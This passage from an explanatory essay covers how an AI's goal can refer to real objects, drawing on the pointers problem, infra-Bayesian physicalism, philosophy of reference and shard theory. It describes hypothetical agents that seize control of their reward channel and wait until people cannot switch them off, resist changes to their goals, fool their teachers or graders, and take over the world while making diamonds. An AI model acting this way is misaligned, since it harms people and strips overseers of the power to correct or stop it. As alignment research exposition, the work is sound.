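This is good evidence that an agent can find an ambiguity in its goal without new rewards, and that one answer from a person can resolve it. But it comes from a single game, and the algorithm is proprietary. The experiment also changed the situation without changing the ontology, since the coin was visible in the training levels and looked the same afterwards. A person could choose between the two goals because the difference was visible in a picture, which wouldn't be true of paperclips in room B. A designer who knows what will vary can also use a simpler remedy, which is to vary it during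 training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that putting the coin in random places in more of the training levels made the failure less common.

### A goal about computations

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel took a more radical approach with infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory of agents that are part of the physical world. They considered giving every hypothesis a map from its physical states to the ontology in which the goal makes sense, much like de Blanc's φ. The drawback is that once a hypothesis includes a definition of paperclips, it takes only a few more bits to add a rule such as "if all the paperclips are red, the laws of physics change". An agent that favours short hypotheses would give hypotheses with such rules far too much probability.

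One alternative is to define the goal by the computations the universe carries out. Hypotheses can differ on whether the world consists of atoms, fields or something else, but they all refer to the same list of possible programs, so the goal stays defined when the physical theory changes.

The agent needs a way to tell which programs a physical world is running. Kosoy and Appel use a method they call the bridge transform. Roughly, the world is running a program if things would look different had the program's output been different. Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1, and a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.2 if it is 0. The difference is 0.7, and the transform implies that the world runs the program with a probability of at least 0.7. If the lamp were equally likely to be on in both cases, and nothing else depended on the output, the world might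 not be running the program.

The theory is called "infra-Bayesian" because it represents beliefs as sets of probability distributions and judges a plan by the worst distribution in the set. With ordinary probabilities, the transform would treat nearly every program as running all the time.

To define a diamond maker, the designer chooses a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning, such as a theory of atoms and bonds. A history with diamonds counts as real if the universe carries out the computations that simulate it. A quantum world in which carbon behaves as chemists expect should carry out these computations, even though carbon atoms aren't basic in it. Unlike the atomic agent, this agent could therefore learn quantum physics and still value ordinary diamonds.

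This agent would apparently also count a sufficiently detailed computer simulation of a diamond as a diamond. The atomic agent ignores the diamonds inside the giant computer, but this one might fill a computer with simulated diamonds and never make a physical one. A paperclip maker of the same kind could simulate paperclips instead of making them from wire if simulation took fewer resources.

The theory also restricts which goals are possible. Running more computations can never make an outcome worse, so the destruction of everything is always the worst case. A paperclip maker's goal fits this restriction, because an empty world is already as bad as possible for it. But the restriction is a problem for people who think some worlds would be worse than nothing, and Kosoy considers this the strongest objection to the theory.

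The designer still has to choose the theory that defines a diamond. Defining diamonds by hardness and appearance might pick out the same things in this universe as defining them by molecular structure, but different things in another universe. Kosoy and Appel say neither definition is the single right choice. They don't yet know how to handle a defining theory that involves chance, and they haven't proved that an agent of this kind would learn well. About a year after publishing the approach, Kosoy reported that she had found no new problems with it but had made little progress on the open ones.

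## What ties the model's paperclips to real ones

Suppose the designer has found the variable that holds the paperclip count and has kept track of it through every change of model, and its value is now nine. That value is only a number in a computer, and the designer wants objects made of wire. The referent of a model element is the thing in the world, if any, that the element stands for. A count of nine could stand for nine paperclips, nine pictures of paperclips, or nothing.

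### The pointers problem

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, asked what people's own values are about. He modelled a person as an agent that has a causal network of variables and chooses actions by their expected utility. Most of the variables are latent, because people sense light and vibrations rather than the trees, cars and other people they value. The inputs to a person's utility function are therefore latent variables in that person's model.

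People also want the world itself to be good, not just their estimate of it. Wentworth gives the example of paying someone to engrave your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If the engraver leaves your name off, you don't get what you paid for, though you may never find out. But the variables people care about belong to a model of the world, and some of them correspond to nothing real. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI could do to satisfy that wish.

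Wentworth calls this the pointers problem because latent variables feel, to the person who has them, like pointers to real things. Solving it means finding which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to a given model's latent variables, and saying what "correspond" means. He thinks it can be solved in many cases. Examining one tree tells an observer something about other trees, and a machine with a very different model could discover that pattern too.

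In one of his examples of what can go wrong without a solution, an AI shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks the person to rank them. The person gives a low rank to worlds with news photographs of mass graves, but overlooks killings that the pictures don't show. The AI concludes that the person wants mass killings to stay out of the news. A factory manager who ranks photographs of trays could similarly teach a machine to keep full trays in front of the camera.

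An agent's utility can even depend on things it never considers. Suppose the paperclip maker values the paperclips in a thousand other factories as much as its own. To choose between the press, at 7.2 paperclips, and the hand tool, at four, it needs only the difference of 3.2, which is the same whether the other factories hold no paperclips or a billion. Wentworth compares this to lazy evaluation, a programming technique that computes a value only when it is needed. As a result, nobody can tell from the agent's choices whether it values the paperclips it cannot affect.

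An agent that values the real state may still be unable to learn how to bring it about. According to *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, learning is impossible in general if the reward depends on a hidden state, even when every mistake can be reversed. Suppose one button adds a paperclip to a sealed room and another removes one, and nothing the agent will ever observe depends on which is which. Practice can't teach the agent which button to press, so it has to start with some knowledge of how the buttons work.

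Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) separates several difficulties that readers had confused with one another. Three are that people can't evaluate whole worlds, that their behaviour doesn't reveal their values, and that a machine that has to satisfy those values might change them instead. A fourth, which was Wentworth's main concern, is that the machine may not divide up the world as people do. This is the difficulty a paperclip maker can't avoid, even though its designer knows exactly what the goal is.

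Demski's example is depression. People talk about it as one hidden cause of many symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI's model contains the symptoms but no hidden cause. The AI shouldn't respond by convincing people that depression has been cured, and it would perform badly if it went back to the cruder human model. Demski proposes that the AI use models that track what people care about, according to those people's own beliefs.

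In the factory, an inspector might believe that her count of a large tray is usually wrong by three and that a set of scales is rarely wrong by even one. She would then want the machine to use the scales, even when they disagree with her. Her beliefs would also lead her to stop trusting the scales if somebody dropped a bolt on the tray. The standard is whether she expects the machine's count to match the true number. If the machine only had to match her count, it could succeed by fooling her.

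### Objections to the pointers problem

In a review of Wentworth's post, Kosoy called the question important but not very new, since de Blanc had already studied how to translate a goal between models. Kosoy also thought the post neglected learning. A person starts with many hypotheses and reweights them as evidence arrives, rather than having one fixed model. The person's utility function must therefore make sense in all of those hypotheses, including the ones without ghosts.

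A reader of Demski's follow-up doubted that the ghost example matters much in practice, arguing that people who learn ghosts aren't real still want to protect their families, because that wish never depended on ghosts. Demski had tried to rule this out by imagining people who justify honesty, hard work and family loyalty by what their ancestors' ghosts would want. If these people learned that ghosts aren't real, they might keep all these values, drop them all or sort through them, and they might not trust their first reaction. The reader's point is less reassuring about a paperclip maker, which has only one value, than about people, most of whom have many separate values.

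Today's language models know what people mean by "paperclip", so they already contain a structure that corresponds to the human concept, which probably makes the concept easier to find. This has strengthened another objection since 2020, but a system can understand a request perfectly without having a goal that depends on the requested thing. In Wentworth's example, an AI earns its reward when a person pushes a button. Asked for a fusion generator, it may know exactly what the person wants and still supply a design with side effects that the person won't notice until after pushing the button.

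### Goals taught by example

A designer who can't find the right variable by hand might teach the goal with labelled examples. Yudkowsky, in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, describes an AI that has to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects in front of its webcam, and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry there. With paperclips and a tray, the labels come from a chain of causes:

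paperclip on the tray → teacher sees it → teacher decides it is a paperclip → teacher presses the button

The camera image is another effect of the paperclip. An agent could take any of these as the thing that the labels are about.

| Case | Pixel pattern | Object on the tray | Teacher's belief | Button press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A paperclip on the tray | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An empty tray | No | No | No | No |
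| An empty tray and a photograph over the lens | Yes | No | No | No |
| A convincing fake that can't hold paper | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| An empty tray and a robot that presses the button | No | No | No | Yes |

If training includes only the cases in the top two rows, all four concepts fit the labels perfectly. A wider range of examples rules out the pixel pattern but can't rule out the button press, because the button press is the label.

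The teacher's mistakes make this worse. In Yudkowsky's example, she slips on a banana peel in the control room and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. The peel explains that label, while no fact about strawberries does. In general, a concept further along the chain can account for everything that happens before it, so it predicts the labels at least as well as an earlier one.

Minimum description length gives a rough idea of when the agent would switch. Suppose the teacher labels 1,000 objects and gets ten wrong, all because of tiredness. An agent that explains the labels by paperclips has to list the ten exceptions, which takes about 78 bits. If a model of the teacher's tiredness takes 500 bits, listing the exceptions is shorter. With 10,000 objects and 100 mistakes, the list takes about 800 bits, so the model of the teacher is shorter. An agent that already understands people for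 other reasons would need far fewer than 500 extra bits. Yudkowsky warns that the problem might therefore appear only after the agent becomes capable enough to model its teacher.

Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* explains that the designer should be communicating that a nearby cause of the image is a paperclip, not that the image is one. An agent with a goal about the cause gains nothing from taping a photograph of paperclips in front of its camera, because the nearby cause of its new image is a sheet of paper. The cause has to be nearby because a photograph of 100 paperclips has 100 real paperclips among its more distant causes, the ones that were in front of another camera when it was taken. The lamp and the press are also causes of an ordinary image of a paperclip, so the designer still has to specify which cause matters.

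Arbital suggests testing an agent that can fool its own sensors and can learn concepts about either its sensor data or the causes of that data. To pass, the agent should learn a goal about a cause and pursue only that goal, even when fooling its sensors would be easier. Hibbard's agent with the switch met part of this standard, but Hibbard described its goal by hand. Yudkowsky would make the test harder by adding a button that the agent can reach and a simulated teacher who makes regular mistakes.

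He also considers several remedies. A conservative agent would stay close to the examples, so if every strawberry in training came from one supermarket, it would get its strawberries there too. An agent could also describe the alternative concepts and ask which one the teacher meant. If it instead tried to find out by pressing the button itself, the result would always suggest that the teacher meant the button.

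The designer could forbid the agent to use its model of the teacher when learning what a paperclip is. Yudkowsky worries that the agent might still use that model in effect, by attributing to paperclips some very complicated property that happens to match whatever fools the teacher. Limiting the complexity of the concept might prevent this, and he thinks machine learning researchers could make progress on the problem.

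Some proposals do without a teacher. *Half-baked idea*, a 2025 LessWrong post, considers an AI that watches a room full of animals on video. The post suggests looking for the model with the most objects that move and behave like the things on the screen. A model of the whole world should contain many more of these than a model of the screen alone. The model's complexity needs a limit, or the agent could fill it with invented animals. A commenter pointed out that atoms or individual cells might also fit the description.

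The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through a simpler case. The game of life is a simulated grid of square cells that follow simple rules, and gliders are small patterns that travel across it. The idea is to identify a glider as the reason certain sensor readings tend to go together. In the factory, the camera count and the reading on the scales usually rise together because of paperclips. A photograph over the lens raises only the camera count. If somebody also put a weight on the scales, the readings would agree for a different reason, and a method of this kind would have to detect the change.

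### An agent that tests where its reward comes from

An agent that still receives labels or rewards while it works can experiment on them. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne based an argument for catastrophe on this in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The box is always right, so the designer has not chosen a bad measure. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward.

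The agent's past rewards fit two models equally well. The reward is the number on the box in what Cohen calls the distal model, and the number the camera records in the proximal model. Cohen and Hutter explain in an essay for The Decoder that the agent can test the models by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model, and the agent then tries to control what the camera records.

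Whether the experiment is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose it earns 0.9 per step honestly, could earn 1 by controlling the camera, and gives the proximal model a probability of only 1%. The experiment costs it one step's reward. Over n further steps, the expected gain is

0.01 × (1 − 0.9) × n = 0.001n

which exceeds the cost of 0.9 once n is greater than 900. An agent that planned for only ten steps would never try the experiment.

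After the experiment, the agent can always make its reward a little safer. Raising the probability of full reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷ might require defences against comets, cosmic rays and people, and these would take energy that people need to survive. Cohen doesn't expect small acts of tampering first, because people would notice and switch the agent off. The agent would do better to wait until nobody could stop it.

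In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen goes through the six assumptions behind the argument, most of which have exceptions.

| Assumption | Possible exception |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | A system that does one narrow task and never needs such hypotheses |
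| It plans rationally and recognises the value of information | An agent that Cohen designed to violate this assumption |
| It has no strong initial preference for the distal model | A chess program, for which "winning earns reward" is far simpler than a model with computers and people in it |
| Experiments cost it little | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Some course of action would give it control of its reward | An agent sealed in a room with its operator, whose rewards end when the door opens |
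| It would win a contest with people over that control | An agent not much more capable than people |

One reply, which AI alignment researcher Alex Turner made in *Reward is not the optimization target*, is that reward strengthens whatever behaviour came before it and need not become the system's goal. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. In each game it has to work out what counts as success, so it must treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal. It can then interfere with that observation, even if nobody calls it reward.

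Other critics point to evolution, which selected people for having descendants without making most of them care about that. Cohen replies that evolution is a slow and crude optimiser. It can select only on events that really happen, and sperm banks are too recent for it to have adapted people to them. A training algorithm with a world model can test a policy on imagined situations before they occur. His answer is plausible for a system that keeps learning what its goal is, but less so for one that learned a fixed task.

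The interviewers asked whether people could block the camera during training and tell the agent that those rewards didn't count. Cohen replied that telling the agent would require some signal, such as another button. The proximal model would then need only a small correction, namely that the reward is what the camera sees unless somebody has pressed the button. He was open to the idea that many such corrections might eventually make the model too complicated for the agent to consider.

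A paperclip maker with a fixed utility function over a variable in its model has no reason to run the experiment. No observation counts as evidence about its goal, so it would learn only about cameras. An agent that learned its goal from labels can be uncertain about that goal, even after the labels have stopped. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.9 to a goal about paperclips and 0.1 to a goal about images of them. Ten strokes in room B have an expected value of 0.9 × 7.2, or 6.48, while taping up a photograph of 100 paperclips has an expected value of 0.1 × 100, or 10. The agent therefore tapes up the photograph, although it thinks this is probably not what its teacher meant.

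Cohen has also worked on pessimistic agents, which judge each plan by the worst of the models they consider plausible. An agent that applied this rule to its two possible goals would score both plans at zero. It would prefer to run the press and have the conveyor bring the paperclips into view, which is worth 7.2 under either goal.

### Paperclips in a simulated universe

So far, "real" paperclips have been the ones in the factory, but the factory is a computer simulation. "Paperclip" could refer to a pattern in the simulation that behaves like a paperclip, a number in the host computer's memory, or a steel object in the room with that computer.

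| Event | Simulated objects | Stored number | Steel objects outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strokes succeed | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Somebody then edits the stored number | 9 | 1,000 | 0 |
| To save memory, the simulator instead deletes the nine objects and keeps their number | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| The simulator sends the same commands to a real press, which makes nine paperclips | 9 | 9 | 9 |

An experimenter can use the stored number as the truth only if nobody edits it and the simulator updates it correctly.

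The philosopher Hilary Putnam described a similar case in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), in which a brain has always lived in a vat of nutrients while a computer supplies all its experiences. Putnam argued that if the brain thought the words "I am a brain in a vat", the thought would be false. A word refers to something only if it is suitably connected to it, and the brain's word "vat" has no such connection to the vat outside. Putnam suggested that its words might refer to things in the simulated image, to the electrical impulses behind its experiences, or to the parts of the program that produce those impulses.

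By this reasoning, if an agent has only known the simulated factory, its count refers to the simulated objects or to the program's record of them, so it isn't mistaken about steel. David Chalmers, another philosopher, defended a related view in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*. He argued that objects in a simulation are real objects made of bits, so people who discovered that they lived in one would have learned something about the physics underneath their world. If the factory agent made the same discovery, it would face another ontological crisis, because it would learn that its wire paperclips are made of bits.

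The choice of referent can change what the agent does. Suppose the agent believes there is a one-in-10,000 chance that its factory is a simulation and that a strange signal would persuade the people outside to make a million steel paperclips. If those paperclips count toward its goal, sending the signal yields an expected 100 paperclips, while using the press yields only 7.2. Restricting the goal to the factory around the agent's sensors would remove the incentive to send the signal, but that description of the factory would need a referent too.

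The reverse problem could arise when a designer trains an agent in simulation and then moves it to a real factory, as robot builders often do. If the agent can still run the old simulation on its own computer, and its utility function counts simulated paperclips, it might make a million there and leave the real wire unused. The designer should test how the agent handles this choice before trusting it with a real press.

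### Simulators that control the data

In 2016, Paul Christiano suggested that beings inside the hypotheses of an agent like AIXI could manipulate its predictions. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and a short program can simulate an entire universe with simple laws. Xu sets out the steps in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Intelligent beings evolve in some of these universes and gradually gain control of more of their universe. The program takes its output from somewhere in that universe, such as one cell sampled at regular intervals. If the beings work out where, they can choose the output. They might then look for another world in which somebody uses this kind of prediction for important decisions, reproduce that person's data exactly, and change the output when a false prediction would benefit them.

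For the factory agent, the camera data would then have two competing explanations. Suppose a direct program needs 1,000 bits for the laws of physics and 500 to pick out the factory's camera from everything else in the universe. The simulators' program needs 800 bits for its own laws and 100 to locate the output. The simulators also have to divide their efforts among many targets, which adds 400 bits to the program for any one target. The simulators' program is then 200 bits shorter, so it starts with 2^200 times the weight of the direct program. If dividing their efforts adds 700 bits instead, the direct program is 100 bits shorter.

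These numbers are invented, and the dispute depends on the true ones. The simulators might save bits by ignoring every camera except those that guide important decisions, which a direct program has no short way to do. If the simulators did need fewer bits overall, a goal about the cause of the camera data would go wrong, because the most probable cause would be a machine in another universe. The agent would then find only as many paperclips in its model as the simulators had chosen to put there.

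*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* argues that such programs do not make up most of the weight. The discussion also includes a story from the simulators' side, in which a civilisation finds that its physics fits into a computing machine with only 22 states and concludes that it may exist inside someone else's calculation.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the full calculation is uncomputable, so beings inside a computable program can neither carry it out nor simulate anyone who does. At best, they could influence people who use an approximation. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* gives the example of a civilisation called Predictoria, which bases its predictions on the full mixture of programs. Simulations of Predictoria outweigh the real one, so it should constantly expect its laws of physics to break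 down, perhaps in many ways at once. A civilisation that saw such predictions fail every day would presumably stop trusting them.

No practical agent searches through programs that contain whole civilisations, because running them would take far too long. The argument mainly shows that the simplest explanation of some camera data need not include the objects that people would say caused the data.

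### What philosophers say about reference

Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a word refer to one thing and not another. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part" or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, since all three are present whenever a rabbit is. Quine argued that the linguist could make any of these translations fit everything the speakers do by adjusting the translations of other words, such as "same".

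Some of these differences don't matter to a paperclip maker. Every paperclip has two undetached halves, so a variable with the value nine might record the number of paperclips or half the number of undetached halves. Cutting a paperclip in two removes one paperclip and two undetached halves, so the two quantities stay equal. An agent that maximised either would choose the same plans.

An agent that counts paperclip stages can choose differently from one that counts whole paperclips. Suppose one plan makes nine paperclips that last an hour, and another makes four that last a day. The first plan makes more paperclips, but it yields only nine paperclip-hours, compared with 96 for the second. The designer can find out which quantity the agent maximises by offering it both plans. Quine's argument therefore gives the designer a reason to check only the rival readings that would lead to different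 choices.

Putnam took the doubt further with his permutation argument. Suppose nine paperclips lie in room B, nine staples lie in room A, and each paperclip has a different staple as its partner. If "paperclip" now means "thing whose partner is a paperclip", and "in room B" means "with a partner in room B", the sentence "there are nine paperclips in room B" is still true, but it is about the staples in room A. If every other word changes in the same way, every true sentence stays true, including sentences about what the camera will show. So correct predictions alone can't determine what the model's terms refer to.

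Putnam argued that it doesn't help to add that "paperclip" refers to whatever causes the count to rise, because this is just another sentence, and "causes" can be reinterpreted along with the rest. David Lewis rejected that argument in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). He held that some properties are more natural than others, in that they mark real similarities between things, and that words refer to the most natural candidates that fit their use. Being a paperclip is a far more natural property than being the partner of one. Naturalness is a condition that a correct interpretation has to meet, so it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the words that describe it.

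A designer who agreed with Lewis would compare interpretations of the model by how natural they are, perhaps using description length as a rough measure. If the factory held 100 staples, specifying which nine of them are the partners of the nine paperclips would add about 41 bits. But a language with a short word for "partner of a paperclip" would reverse the comparison, so the designer should check that the favoured interpretation has a short description in several reasonable languages. Lewis thought naturalness is a fact about the world, not about a language. A natural latent is one candidate for a more objective measure, at least for everyday things.

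In the causal theories of reference that Putnam and Saul Kripke developed in the 1970s, what a word refers to depends instead on the history of its use. Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes exactly like water but has a different chemical composition. He argued that the word "water" on Earth doesn't refer to that liquid, because people's use of the word goes back to samples of H₂O. The designer should therefore check what was on the trays when the agent learned its concept, and trace the route from those objects to the variable. Each sample was also a piece of wire, a piece of steel and an item of stationery, so the designer still has to say which kind the samples were examples of.

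A simple causal theory also has trouble explaining mistakes. If both paperclips and photographs of them make the count rise, the variable might refer to "paperclip or photograph", and then counting a photograph would not be a mistake. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, proposed that the error depends on the correct use. Photographs raise the count only because paperclips do, but paperclips would raise it even if photographs did not.

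An experimenter could test for this by training or editing copies of the model. The variable passes Fodor's test if a copy can learn to ignore photographs of paperclips and still count real ones, while removing the model's response to real paperclips also removes its response to photographs. If every change that removes either response also removes the other, the variable probably stands for a pattern in the image.

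Teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan developed in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), explains reference by function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier hearts to survive and be copied. In the same way, an internal state refers to whatever it had to track to be useful. A much-discussed example is a frog that snaps at small dark moving things. If it catches a lead pellet, it has made a mistake, because its ancestors survived by catching flies.

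Critics answer that where frogs evolved, nearly all small dark moving things were flies, so natural selection didn't distinguish between the two. A model's training may leave the same ambiguity between paperclips and images of them. The designer should therefore search the training record for cases in which following the paperclips led to better predictions than following the image. An example would be a recording in which somebody taped a photograph over the lens and later removed it, revealing the paperclips that the press had made in the meantime. Without such cases, teleosemantics gives little reason to say that the variable's function is to track paperclips rather than images of them.

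## Giving the agent its goal by training

A designer who can't define a paperclip can still reward an agent for doing something useful with one. If the agent already has a concept of paperclips, enough reward might lead it to use that concept when choosing actions. The designer then wouldn't have to find the concept in the world model or write a utility function over it.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a network so that actions that led to reward become more likely. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describe this as selection among cognitive patterns. A pattern that makes a robot more likely to grab trash when trash is near gains influence if grabbing trash earns reward. They call a pattern a motivation if it favours the actions that the AI believes will lead to a particular result. In the factory, an agent with a habit of picking up visible paperclips has no reason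 to run the press in room B, but an agent motivated to have more paperclips does, because its world model predicts that the press will make them.

### Turner's plan for a diamond-making AI

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner (2022) describes a scenario in which ordinary training methods produce an AI that makes a large number of diamonds. The AI also kills everyone and takes over the world, which Turner allows because the exercise tests only whether designers can choose what an AI ends up wanting. He relies on shard theory, which treats values as "shards", learned influences on decisions that become active in particular situations. For example, someone might want pretzels only when a bag of them is nearby.

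The network first learns to predict a huge collection of data that features diamonds more often than usual. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. By this point it should have a concept of diamonds close to the human one.

The designers then reward the robot for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching other things, such as a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object. They can inspect the network and adjust these scenes until only the diamond concept separates the rewarded cases from the penalised ones. Turner expects the easiest change to the network to be adding a rule like "if a diamond is near, approach it". The agent doesn't yet know that it is in training, so it can't be behaving well just to protect another goal. An occasional mistaken reward does little harm because it only slightly strengthens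 an irrelevant habit, such as turning round near walls.

The designers offer the agent lotteries to keep it from settling for a few diamonds. It can take two diamonds for certain or a 50% chance of five, which is worth 2.5 on average. They reward it for choosing the gamble and penalise it for choosing the certain two.

Harder tasks follow, such as chess games and mazes, always with a diamond at the end. The agent also develops shards for winning games, gaining power, pleasing people and getting reward. Turner expects the diamond shard to remain the strongest because every reward comes with a diamond. He also expects the diamond concept to survive improvements to the world model. As long as the concept guides the agent to reward, training keeps strengthening it, and an odder concept is unlikely to replace it.

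Eventually the agent understands its own training. If it still bases its choices mainly on diamonds, it will reject any change that it expects would make it care less about them, because that would lead to fewer diamonds. It can test updates on copies of itself and go back to an earlier version if something goes wrong. It also has a reason to resolve conflicts between its shards. An agent that stops to look at one diamond may miss a chance to acquire 100 more, whereas collecting the 100 first and looking afterwards would satisfy both desires. Turner thinks resolving such conflicts would merge the shards into a single stable utility function.

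He lists several open questions, including whether shard theory is right and whether the diamond shard would form at all. He also asks what happens when an agent that thinks of itself as a robot discovers that it is a program spread across a server farm, since it is then unclear what being near a diamond means. This would be an ontological crisis, but a method like de Blanc's would have no old utility function to translate, because nobody wrote the goal down.

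The plan also depends heavily on the order of training. A reader of Turner's post suspected that order matters less in very large networks, where each update makes only a tiny change. Training might then strengthen every pattern that would have helped, instead of building up the diamond shard at the expense of the rest. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a simple model in which the strategies explored first can determine what the system ends up learning. This supports Turner's plan, although a toy model can't show how strong the effect is in a large network.

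### Soares's reply

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the diamond problem originated, answered Turner in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022). He argued that training only on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards them, and that tasks hard enough to make it intelligent would also reward other internal goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner agreed that other goals would form, but pointed out that his agent finds a diamond at the end of every hard task. He also thought reinforcement could make the agent more capable than the people it had imitated, by teaching it to combine their skills better.

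Soares also expected the agent to pick up goals that resemble the intended one, such as glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to diamonds. Turner asked why these would replace the goal of having diamonds instead of existing alongside it. He accepted that the right shard might not form and called this one of the main ways his story could fail, but he thought research could probably solve the problem. In the factory, an agent that wants to be near paperclips could behave exactly like one that wants there to be more of them, until it had to choose between sitting beside a full tray and running the press next door.

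Soares and Turner disagree most about what happens when the agent reflects on its own goals. Soares doubts that the strongest shard would necessarily win. He gives the example of a person who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it, and whose unease may prevail after some thought. Turner replies that an agent that decides mainly on the basis of diamonds would not adopt a utility function that leads to no diamonds.

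Turner's reply is convincing if the diamond shard is in control while the agent reflects, but this is disputed. One commenter thought that shards for seeking power or doing science would have an advantage because they are more closely tied to the agent's planning. The agent might then treat its attraction to diamonds as many people treat a craving for ice cream, as something to plan around rather than something valuable in itself. Another commenter suggested putting the agent in situations that make it reflect, and rewarding it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. But by then the agent might understand the rewards well enough to give the desired answer just to get them, so Turner's reason for trusting the early training would no longer apply.

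Commenters also debated human evolution, with one pointing out that people have kept having children as they have become more powerful, even though they have many separate desires and no single drive to spread their genes. Another answered that birth rates tend to fall as education and income rise, because people can more easily satisfy their other desires. On this evidence, a trained goal might survive in a much weaker form. A paperclip maker with a weakened goal would still make some paperclips, but it could use most of its wire for something else.

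Turner and Soares also disagree about what would count as success. Soares wants to know how to aim any intelligent system, even an idealised one with unlimited computing power, at a definite target. He thinks an AI that happened to make some diamonds would teach us little about how to do that. Turner thinks building an agent that cares about only one quantity is extremely hard and unnatural. He adds that assuming unlimited computing power encourages people to think about agents that search for the highest-scoring possible plan, which he calls a serious trap.

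### Searching hard against a learned concept

Suppose a designer trains a paperclip classifier and has a planner look for the plan that produces the most objects the classifier accepts. The classifier makes no mistakes on 10,000 ordinary objects from the factory. It also happens to accept a tiny wire spiral, which can't hold paper and which nobody has ever made. A paperclip takes 10 cm of wire and a spiral takes 1 cm. With 900 cm of wire, the planner has these options:

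| Plan | Classifier's count | Real paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Use all the wire for paperclips | 90 | 90 |
| Use half the wire for each | 495 | 45 |
| Use all the wire for spirals | 900 | 0 |

The planner chooses the spirals. Its predictions may be perfect, unlike those of a planner that exploits its model's prediction errors. It correctly predicts that the factory will contain 900 spirals, but the classifier, which was right about every object in the test, mislabels every object the factory makes as a paperclip.

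As with prediction errors, a planner that considers more plans is more likely to find such a mistake, so a classifier that is reliable enough for a weak planner may be useless to a stronger one.

Some people hope that more robust classifiers will help. Ordinary image classifiers can mistake a cat for a dog after changes to the image that no person would notice. Researchers have trained others that are much harder to fool. When they gradually altered a picture until one of these classifiers classified it as a different animal, the picture came to look like that animal to people too. A planner that searched for plans that scored highly on a similarly robust paperclip classifier might make things that people would also call paperclips.

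It would also help if the classifier gave unfamiliar objects a low probability of being paperclips. If it gives a spiral a 5% chance, 900 spirals count as only 45 expected paperclips, so the planner makes the 90 real ones. But the probability has to be below 10%, because a spiral uses a tenth as much wire as a paperclip. For a shape that uses a hundredth as much, it has to be below 1%. The planner in effect looks for the shape with the highest probability per centimetre of wire, so the classifier has to give a low enough probability to every shape that uses little wire, including shapes nobody has imagined. Existing defences mostly deal with small changes to familiar images, which is a much easier task.

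Wrongly rejecting some paperclips matters less than wrongly accepting other objects. If the classifier accepts only silver paperclips, the planner still makes 90 silver paperclips. A designer might therefore prefer a classifier that is too strict.

Turner proposes not building an agent that searches for whatever its concept rates most highly. He argues that an agent that values diamonds would not search for an input that its diamond concept would wrongly rate highly. To consider doing so, the agent would have to be able to think about its own concepts, and it could then predict that the search would lead to few diamonds. Turner compares this to valuing time with friends. You wouldn't be attracted to a plan to make yourself falsely believe that you had spent the day with them, because you can foresee that you would only be daydreaming.

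This deals well with plans that the agent recognises as self-deception, but less well with the spirals. If the agent's own concept of a paperclip includes spirals, it sees a plan to make 900 paperclips and has no reason to be suspicious. Turner accepts that agents might make a few mistakes of this kind by accident. His agent might make fewer than an exhaustive search would, if it mostly considers plans similar to those that worked before. But the planner that the diamond shard guides in his story could well think of spirals, since it is flexible enough to work out how to take over the world's server farms, which it was never rewarded for doing.

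### The coin and the cheese

Early experiments on what trained agents pursue used simple games. In a 2021 study, agents trained on CoinRun kept running to the right after the coin had moved. Other agents in the same study learned to find cheese in the top right-hand corner of a maze, and many still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In 2023, Turner and several colleagues examined a related network, which had trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right. They found eleven channels, each a small internal map, that tracked the position of the cheese. They could partly steer the agent towards chosen squares by editing these channels. The network seemed to have several goals, including reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, and each goal's influence depended on the situation.

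The result fits Turner's picture of shards, and it shows that a trained network can represent a goal in a form that people can find and change. But the agent could see the whole maze from above, including the cheese, so it didn't need a model of anything hidden. The experiment is therefore little evidence about whether reward can train an agent to base its choices on paperclips in a room it can't see.

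### Does the model want what its grader rewards?

Language models learn much of their behaviour from a grader, an automated process that scores their output. A model could learn to do what its users and developers intend, or it could learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. Both lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what was intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

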